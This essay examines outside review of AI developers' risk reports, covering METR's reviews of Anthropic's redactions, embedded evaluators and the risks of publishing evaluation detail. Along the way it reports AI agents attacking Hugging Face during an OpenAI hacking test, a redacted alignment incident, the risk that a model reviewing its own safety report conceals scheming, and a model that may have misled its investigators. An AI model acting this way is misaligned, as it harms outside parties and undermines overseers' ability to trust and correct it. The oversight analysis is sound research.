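| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
| Redactions assessed | All, by type | Five | None |
| Anthropic's conclusion | METR agrees | METR agrees | METR agrees |
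| Published evidence | Strong enough in total | Several weak subclaims | Inadequate |

In the March review, METR (2026) checked the reasons Anthropic gave for its five redactions, which were intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR accepted the first four, although one of those passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It thought Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the fifth. These are small corrections, but only someone who had read the hidden text could make them. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

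The May review concerned one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development, so the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 percent.

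Anthropic contacted five employees who had at first chosen a different answer, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR knew about the missing response from its correspondence with the company, so a reader of the public report could not have found the mistake.

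METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It could convey this only because it judged each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement, instead of simply approving or rejecting the report.

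METR also relied on public experience in March, when it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). This is a concern for models that companies use internally and never release, because a reviewer has to find that reassurance in the developer's own records.

METR did not apply the redaction tests in May. Anthropic had not asked it to comment on specific redactions, and the section relied substantially on evidence that the company had never put in the report, including internal test suites and the survey itself. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to omit this evidence. As with California's summaries, the tests apply only to removed text, not to material left out from the start.

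The February report also had a more obvious gap. In the table of contents, Anthropic listed one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". Its position between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights suggests a subject, but the public has no other information about it.

METR's 2026 reviews are more open than its first in one respect. METR published two versions of each, one on Anthropic's original document and one on the revision it expected, and recommended that readers use the version on the original. In May, Anthropic planned to make clear that one employee had not answered the question, so METR dropped that complaint from the second version. If METR had published only the second version, its public account would not have mentioned the mistake.

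### Anthropic's rules since July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out when it may redact a risk report and when an outsider must read the full version. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to aim for as few redactions as possible and lists four grounds for them:

- **Legal compliance**, which covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations.
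- **Intellectual property**, including trade secrets and technical details of models and training.
- **Public safety**, where somebody could use the information to cause harm.
- **Privacy** of individuals.

Anthropic's reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, whereas California's law limits developers to listed grounds. Because Anthropic's policy rules out very little, a reviewer's opinion of the justification matters more under the policy than under the law.

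Since version 3.4, Anthropic has been required to disclose the existence of each redaction. The company noted that its previous risk report, the one with the untitled appendix, already met this standard. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, though it expects many of these reasons to be very general.

Employees provide another check, since at least 200 must receive the complete report and can raise concerns if they think the public version omits something important. Until July, Anthropic had promised the complete report to everyone with regular clearance. It restricted access because some information may be both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive for a growing company to share that widely. Anthropic therefore expects to withhold information that bears on its conclusions.

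Outside review is mandatory only when a report meets two conditions. First, it must be "significantly redacted", which means that the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. They must remove so much that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree. The chief executive, the board, the officer responsible for the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report fits this description. (The trust is a body of outside trustees who elect part of Anthropic's board.)

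Second, the report must cover a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as a model that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or one that accompanies a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research. If no model has reached that level, Anthropic has no duty to get outside review, even when outsiders cannot assess the report it publishes.

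The model in the invented test would not trigger a review, because it cannot run an AI company's research. Its developer would meet only the first condition, even if it blacked out the scores, the threat model and the description of the filter so that nobody outside could judge the biological risk.

The second condition also depends on Anthropic's judgment of its own models, so a developer that underestimates its model would skip the review that might have corrected the estimate. In May, METR reviewed evidence on a closely related question and found the central survey too weak to support much confidence.

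Anthropic can fairly reply that full reviews are slow and that few organisations are qualified to do them. It describes outside review as an experiment and says it will work toward making comprehensive public review its normal practice. If reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to prioritize the most powerful models. But readers need an outside reviewer because of the redactions. An outsider with privileged access adds less when readers can check the argument themselves, however powerful the model is, and readers who can't check it need help even if the model falls short of automating research. The first condition, which concerns redactions, would work better alone, perhaps with a shorter review for models whose risks are clearly small.

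The trust can fill some of this gap. Since April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy has let it request an outside review of all or part of any risk report (Anthropic, 2026). The results may be public or private, though a private review would do little for outside readers.

Once a full review begins, the rules are fairly generous to the reviewer. Anthropic may hide text from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not because it fears leaks. The reviewer must address all four redaction tests, though the wording on materiality is still narrow. The reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

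Anthropic's request for public comments within 30 days looks optimistic. METR's first review took 69 days from receiving the draft to publication. The May review covered only one section, and METR still needed 52 days to produce its final drafts. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers, which would save time and let biologists review the material on biology. METR acknowledged in May that it lacked expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity. But dividing the report risks leaving nobody to read the whole argument, and a mistake can lie in an assumption that two sections share.

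### The incident missing from the August report

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, tested these rules. Before publication, the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Anthropic published the result with the report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it.

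Claude noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also pointed out that a method for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Finally, it objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, or how well their behavior matches what their developer intends. Claude argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that the company could have published an abstracted version.

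Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile. The report still did not include the incident.

An abstracted version need not reveal much. To take an invented example, a company could write that a model had taken an unauthorized action during internal work, that staff had noticed two days later, and that nobody outside the company had suffered harm. Readers would learn how serious the event was and how long it went unnoticed, without learning how to repeat it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding even that much. The real incident might involve another organisation, or a weakness that engineers had not yet repaired. The public cannot tell whether it did, which is the kind of question the justification and balance tests are supposed to answer.

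In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reviewed the company's 186-page document and was modestly reassured, but only on the assumption that the hidden incidents would not change his assessment much. He was impressed that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed so many embarrassing failures. He would have drawn the opposite conclusion if these were a small sample of many similar ones, or if the company was withholding something worse. A reviewer who had read the redacted passage could have told him in a single sentence whether his assumption was reasonable.

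Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review, however many or important the redactions were, because the company had concluded that none of its models met the threshold for automated research. The trust could have requested a review but had not done so when the report appeared. thezvi thinks it should request one, at least for the next report.

The August report also covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and does not plan to release. The Next Web notes that Model 2 had not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests. Outsiders will not get the months of experience with Model 2 that they had with Opus 4.6, so a reviewer's access to internal evidence would be more useful here than in any of METR's three reviews.

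Anthropic has handled other reports differently. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic said that some outside reviewers would receive the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The company is evidently willing to show outsiders this kind of material without being required to, but readers can't count on it doing so for any particular report.

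### What a developer's own model can show

Claude's review took 24 minutes. No human could read so much of a company's internal record in that time, and METR has not described having such broad access to messages and code. A developer could easily repeat the exercise on every draft. Claude also revealed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the official estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Companies seldom publish this kind of information, although disclosing internal disagreement is one of the STREAM criteria for a good model report.

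The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a complaint about its own secrecy, so the complaint is decent evidence that the redacted incident matters. The complaint also draws attention to the most awkward gap in the report, so it is probably not the kind of mild criticism a company could publish to make the rest of a review look credible. Claude's judgment that the section was candid is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic trained Claude, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the result. Readers would also need to know how many times Anthropic ran the review, since a developer could run it ten times and publish the version it liked best.

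Using a model as the reviewer is a bigger problem when the report is about that model's own trustworthiness. Anthropic's report considers whether Claude models might secretly work against the company. If they did, a Claude model would be a poor judge of the report, because it might approve a draft that missed this. Using a rival company's model would reduce the problem, but Anthropic would have to give a competitor's product access to its secrets.

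A developer's model is therefore most useful for finding passages for people to examine. Its complaint about the redacted incident is specific enough for a human reviewer to check in an afternoon. A better rule would require an outside reviewer to read any passage that draws such a complaint. Anthropic could also measure how well the model does this by removing important facts from old drafts and counting how many of the omissions it notices.

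### Who chooses the reviewer

A human reviewer can have conflicts of interest too, most obviously because the developer chooses the reviewer. Anthropic selects its reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust has to approve the choice. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

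These rules deal well with conflicts of interest that come from shares or spouses, but less well with a reviewer's ordinary wish to be invited back. The policy's example of who should not review is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A team that got most of its income from AI developers and the rest from a foundation would not fit that description. The policy also does not require reviewers to disclose who funds them, though that rule would be easy to add. Even an organisation that lives on donations may depend on access to unreleased models for the work that attracts its donors.

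METR's record is some evidence that a reviewer can be critical and keep its access. In May it called Anthropic's published evidence inadequate, and in August Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR. But METR has agreed with the main conclusion in all three reviews, so its record doesn't show how Anthropic would respond if METR told it that a risk was high.

Anthropic could have blocked such a verdict in May. Its nondisclosure agreement with METR lets the company check reviews for confidential information before publication. In 2025, the two had an informal understanding that this check would not extend to METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. For the May review, however, METR disclosed that Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions.

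A veto does harm mainly by keeping reviews from the public, so one published review is weak evidence that the veto is harmless. Anthropic did give METR one protection by allowing it to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If METR had announced the review and then published nothing, people would have asked why. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of confidential details. Anthropic's July policy is consistent with that because it leaves reviewers otherwise free to publish, so a veto would contradict the policy.

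SecureBio's staff, by contrast, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra themselves, so they did not have to rely on the developer's description of the results. OpenAI received their findings before release, and the public received them afterwards. This gives a developer time to fix problems, but customers begin using a model before they can read the testers' account. SecureBio also tested for one kind of danger, whereas METR examined the reasoning behind a company's overall estimate of risk. METR combined the two approaches to some extent when it evaluated GPT-5 and asked OpenAI to confirm a similar list of assumptions.

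Developers can choose whether to invite an outside reviewer. Illinois will remove that choice from 2028, but its auditors will check compliance, not model safety. Reviewers would have less incentive to please developers if an outside body assigned them and paid them from a levy on developers, much as New York will fund its new office. Anthropic's trust could take a step in that direction now by choosing the reviewer itself.

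Even an independent reviewer who reads the full report depends on what the company included. When Anthropic published its February report, its biological filters had been off for months on the platforms that contractors used, and the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". A reviewer with the complete February report would have found no redaction covering the gap, because Anthropic had apparently not noticed it. Someone would have had to examine the systems directly to find it.

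## Evaluators working inside the company

Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* to make the point that a long report can still be incomplete.

An embedded assessment takes part of this choice away from the company. Outside evaluators, usually working in the company's offices, get employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents, and can look for things that nobody thought to put in a report.

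### Asking for more

An evaluator inside Anthropic could have discovered that the company's biological filters had been off for months on contractor platforms. The evaluator could have asked for a list of every place where the model was running and sent a test question through each one, but might not have thought to do so.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, want evaluators to combine documents, direct tests of systems and conversations with staff, so they can check each source against the others. For example, a written policy might require staff to review every alert within a day, while the logs show a week's backlog, and the engineer on duty may know why. Developers should grant any request for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and they should tell the evaluator the reason.

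An investigation at OpenAI shows how much a follow-up request can add. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they noted in a draft report that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. METR substantially revised its report as a result. A reviewer who had received only a finished document would not have been able to get the additional transcripts.

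### Keeping sensitive material in the building

Working on site also makes it easier to protect what evaluators see. A remote evaluator may need to send login details over the internet, and anyone who steals them could reach the model too. On site, the developer can provide its own laptops, log what evaluators open and check any notes they want to take away.

Other fields already work this way. In American patent cases, one side's experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer, without taking copies. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. In the invented biology test, a virologist could check the answer key in such a room without taking a copy out of the building.

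Some information will still reach people outside its compartment. Evaluators overhear conversations, and staff may tell them things they have never told their managers. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating evaluators from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. They note that evaluators under strict rules might pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

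Staff may also become more guarded and move awkward discussions to channels that the evaluators cannot see. Companies also worry that a court can demand what an evaluator has written. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report it had commissioned from a security consultant on a data breach. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand where the law allows, but it cannot override the demand.

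### Four levels of public disclosure

After the evaluators report their findings to the company, someone has to decide what to tell the public. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels. The table applies them to an invented case in which evaluators spend three weeks checking whether a repaired biology filter runs on all of a company's internal tools.

| Level | What the public would learn | What a reader could conclude |
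|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | Nothing, including whether anyone had looked |
| Statement that a review occurred | Who checked the filter, why, and on which dates | The company let outsiders in; the filter may or may not work |
| Summary report | The filter was missing from some tools; the evaluators could not see older logs; they recommend two changes | How serious the problem is, for a reader who trusts the evaluators |
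| Detailed report | How they tested each tool, how often the filter failed, what they could not explain and which terms limited them | Whether the evidence supports the evaluators' conclusion |

Even a review at the first level can help, because the company can still repair its filter. At the second level, readers may take "independent experts examined our safeguards" to mean that the experts were satisfied, though the statement would be equally true if they had found serious flaws.

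The public can first learn of bad news at the third level, through a summary. If the summary describes the evaluators' access, readers can also judge how much to trust it. But the company and the evaluators may disagree about what belongs in a short document. The company might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even though it could be the best evidence of a weak safeguard.

A detailed report lets other specialists disagree with the evaluators and can show other companies how to look for the same fault. But it takes longer to prepare and contains more that might need redacting. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, each with a reply from the developer stating which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the others. I think a summary would satisfy most customers, but it would leave them relying on the evaluators'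 judgment as much as they now rely on the company's.

### The exit clause

An exit clause lets a developer block the release of the evaluators' findings, but the public would still learn that the review took place, along with its purpose and dates. In the hypothetical case, a company that disliked a detailed report could reduce it to the statement in the second row of the table.

The argument for such a clause is that a nervous company may not let evaluators in without one. An unpublished review is still better than none, because it may lead the company to repair a filter. Anthropic had a similar power, a veto over METR's May 2026 review.

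However, a developer is most tempted to use the exit clause when the findings are worst. Readers who see only a purpose and two dates may suspect this, but they cannot tell a damning report from a dispute over trade secrets. They may not even know that the developer used the clause, since some engagements never promise a report. If a developer insists on an exit clause, the agreement should at least let the evaluators say that the developer has used it, which would reveal no secrets.

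Charnock and colleagues list the exit clause as an option, but they want future agreements to guarantee that developers cannot block findings. That guarantee seems right for a permanent team. An exit clause makes more sense in a first trial, when neither side knows what the work will involve.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two embedded assessments took place in the first eight months of 2026. The first was at Anthropic, and METR published its account of it on 26 March. METR also included the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

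| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pilot test of the monitoring of internal agents | Investigation of the Hugging Face incident |
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days in three visits; two days planned |
| Limits on access | The work covered only some of the monitoring systems | No use of the main model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data |
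| Developer's control over publication | METR could publish the wider risk report without the companies' approval | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
| Marking of omissions | Not every cut in the wider report marked; a general statement that no unmarked cut was important | Some cuts marked or described; a similar general statement |

OpenAI had more control over the second report than over the first, although METR wrote both and OpenAI took part in both. It may have wanted more control because the investigation concerned an attack on another company and OpenAI was still working out what had happened. But the public also had more reason to want an independent account.

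OpenAI also had a large influence on what was investigated. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and requested one of the seven agreed questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, the quality of its own investigation, and how the agents' behavior had arisen in training.

One day before signing the agreement, METR had published an outline of what such investigations should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. METR could do neither at OpenAI, which said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Having the same access as employees, the usual standard for embedded work, is therefore not always enough to answer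 a question. OpenAI did make nine researchers available and provided more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. One bracketed note marks where OpenAI removed some context about the main model's training to protect intellectual property. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. At the top of the report, METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions.

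This assurance is a one-sentence version of the materiality test from METR's earlier reviews. It is useful because readers don't have to wonder about every unmarked gap. But it depends entirely on METR's judgment of what was important, and OpenAI could suggest changes to the report's emphasis and tone as well as its facts. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and thought that if companies would not offer this, the law should require it after sufficiently severe incidents.

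Time limited the evaluation as much as the contract did. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled its staff. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, which few evaluators could afford to buy.

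### The September 2026 commitments

Both engagements were temporary, and the developer had to agree to each one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other leading developers.

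Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

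This commitment is broader than the policy Anthropic adopted in July, which requires outside review only of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. An embedded team could examine a model without waiting for a report, even an internal model that the company never plans to release.

Charnock and colleagues list the permitted grounds for redaction in Amodei's proposal as security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and the confidences of third parties. Commercial sensitivity makes the rule about unfavourable findings hard to apply, because customers might leave if they heard about almost any serious failure. The rule works only if "commercially sensitive" refers to information a competitor could use, such as a training method, and excludes damage to the company's reputation. In the invented case, Anthropic or any other developer could then redact how its filter works but not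 the fact that the filter was missing. Evaluators could partly enforce this distinction by stating whether each redaction affects their conclusions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that his company would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support, a much weaker commitment.

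Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He also proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for American AI legislation, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. A law could set the terms that each company now negotiates for itself, including who may block a report.

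### When the company does not act

A public report on an unrepaired flaw might help attackers find it, so evaluators need someone they can tell privately before it is fixed.

METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for this. None was needed for one serious fault, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of hearing about it. Charnock and colleagues do not want to rely on such goodwill. They propose that evaluators report first to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety and must oversee the response. At Anthropic, this could be the Responsible Scaling Officer.

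That person may lack the authority to delay a profitable release, or may not want to. Serious or unresolved concerns should therefore go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A board can overrule managers, but it must be independent enough to be willing to do so.

As a last step, evaluators would write a separate, largely unredacted report for a government agency. The agreement would specify in advance which agency receives the report and what it must still leave out. Charnock and colleagues reserve this step for exceptional cases, such as an imminent danger or a possible crime, and expect it to be difficult to establish while companies can decline to host evaluators. It would fill a gap in the state reporting laws, under which officials mostly hear from the developer itself.

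The paper does not define when a concern becomes serious enough to move up a step. A deadline would help; for example, the agreement could require that any high-severity flaw still open after 14 days go to the board. Evaluators who leave after three weeks might never know whether the company met the deadline, which is one reason to prefer a permanent team.

An individual evaluator may also disagree with their organisation about whether to raise a concern. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to protect evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their employer if they report serious risks to the authorities, and to exempt such reports from confidentiality. Contractual protection matters because whistleblower laws such as California's may not cover outside evaluators.

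### Independence after months on site

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year will probably come to like some of them. They may also hope to work there one day, or worry that a harsh report will end the arrangement. Any of these could make them judge the company less harshly without noticing.

Even in a short engagement, evaluators face pressure to maintain good relations with the company. METR disclosed in its OpenAI report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. These considerations influenced its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and few organisations would have been this candid. But the readers most affected by those judgment calls cannot see the alternative wording.

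Banking and nuclear regulators have long experience of inspectors who work on site:

| Risk | Safeguard elsewhere | How it could apply to AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a job | Some senior US bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised for one year | A similar wait before joining the developer, or a rival |
| Growing familiarity | Regulators rotate on-site inspectors | New evaluators for successive reviews |
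| Dependence on one person's judgment | At least two resident inspectors work at each US nuclear plant | No evaluator works alone |
| Hidden ties | Audit firms describe relevant relationships in writing before an engagement and every year after | Published list of funding, credits and personal links |
| A staged picture | International nuclear inspectors can arrive unannounced | Spot checks by the embedded team |

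Rotation is the hardest of these to copy, because an evaluator may need weeks to understand a company's systems and few people have the skills to replace them. Charnock et al. suggest that an evaluator's colleagues who are not based at the company could review the findings periodically. This would be much easier, but they would have to read the underlying evidence, not just a polished draft, to notice that someone had softened the findings.

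The approval process for nuclear inspectors would be a bad model for AI evaluation. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent before it can assign a particular inspector there, a rule meant partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI developer with the same right to refuse could keep out anyone known for writing critical reports. If developers need to screen evaluators for security, they should have to give a reason when they reject one.

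A waiting period or a second inspector also does nothing to reduce the threat that evaluators will lose access. The US bank regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their conclusions. AI evaluators have no comparable right to stay, though a law of the kind Amodei proposes could give them one.

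## Whether published detail helps misuse or spoils tests

Supporters of the four positions can agree on what an evaluation record contains but disagree about what would happen if a developer published it. An answer key might help someone grow a virus, or it might add nothing to what that person could already find. It might also end up in the next model's training data and make the test useless. Researchers have good evidence about the damage to tests but very little about whether publication helps attackers.

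### Measuring the extra harm

To measure how much a publication helps attackers, a researcher would have to compare people who have it with similar people who don't, while letting both groups search the web and question the same AI models. To use invented numbers, suppose that 30 of 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed without the answer key from the invented biology test, and 33 would succeed with it. Publication would then have caused three of the successes, even if all 33 successful attackers had read the key.

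How much a published answer helps misuse depends on what models will already tell people. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu (2025) told Congress that language models have broader biology knowledge than any individual human. Publishing an answer adds little if models give it freely, but it lets people get around any filter that blocks it. The harm from an old document can therefore rise when developers improve their safeguards.

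Whether published detail helps misuse also depends on the attackers' skill. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. The size of this group varies with the finding. Almost anyone could use the wording that gets past the invented filter, but a novice with the answer key still needs a laboratory, materials and practice.

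Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify a publication by saying that existing papers contain most of it or that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. This conflicts with the puzzle comparison of Lewis and colleagues, who judge a fact by how much it adds. Their comparison is the right way to measure the effect of one publication but a poor rule for a whole industry. If ten developers each publish 40 answers because 40 more hardly matter, attackers end up with 400.

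### The novice trial

In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

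Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, so the trial showed no significant benefit from AI. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

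The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

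Both groups in the trial could read anything on the open internet, and the model was the only planned difference between them, so the trial measured how much the model helped. Hong and colleagues did not test how much a published evaluation helps. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same models and give only one group the answer key or the transcripts.

Their results still offer some indirect evidence. The internet group had textbooks, protocols and videos, yet only five of its 76 members completed the core tasks, so a lack of written instructions was probably not their main difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected beginners to find difficult without a mentor, so public material can evidently teach some of what experts think people must learn in person.

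An answer key checked by experts might also correct some of the models' mistakes. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and supplies.

AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written and programming problems from eight biology-related tests. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most participants (89.6 percent) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. This suggests that a published answer might have added little for people using those models.

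For one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave novices the published paper that described the method they needed. They think this probably reduced the advantage of having AI, since participants no longer had to find the key source. This hints that a good document can replace some of a model's help, but nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the study can't show how much the paper contributed.

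### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer withholding a model because it feared misuse. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest of four versions in February, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November.

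Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to study misuse, bias and detection. In May it also published text samples from all four versions so that others could start building detectors. A developer could similarly publish the parts of an evaluation record that help defenders and restrict the parts that an attacker could use directly.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the initial announcement. If they were right, the publicity created a small attention hazard.

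OpenAI's concern about convincing fake news was reasonable. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated hand-picked stories from the two largest versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI could not tell whether there was no visible misuse because few people wanted to produce such stories or because the delay had kept the best tool from them. It also could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and its staff were assessing their own decision before the public had used the largest version.

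Two master's students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Stability AI's staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, failed faster. The company at first let people use the model only through a hosted service, but someone leaked its weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

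OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for restricting evaluation findings. Anyone with the model could generate text immediately, whereas most findings only describe what a model can do. The most similar item in an evaluation record is a working method of getting past a filter.

### Software flaws and pathogens

The students at Brown criticized OpenAI's long delay by comparing it with practice in computer security. In that field, researchers who find a flaw first warn the company responsible so that it has time to release a fix, then often publish after only about a month. Critics of secrecy about AI have borrowed many of their arguments from computer security.

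Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing flaws often works well for software. Programmers can usually write a repair within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Hackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work they discuss, adds that publicity encourages programmers to improve their code. He contrasts this with a military, which hides its minefields because it has little to learn from outsiders.

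Shevlane and Dafoe make arguments about how disclosure works, but they do not count attacks before and after companies or researchers disclosed flaws. Their paper therefore does not estimate how much harm publication prevents or causes, even in software.

Biology lacks most of the conditions that make disclosure useful. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, and even a successful vaccine takes time to develop and has to be given to people one at a time. Knowing how to make a pathogen also may not help much in defending against it. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear weapons, noting that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

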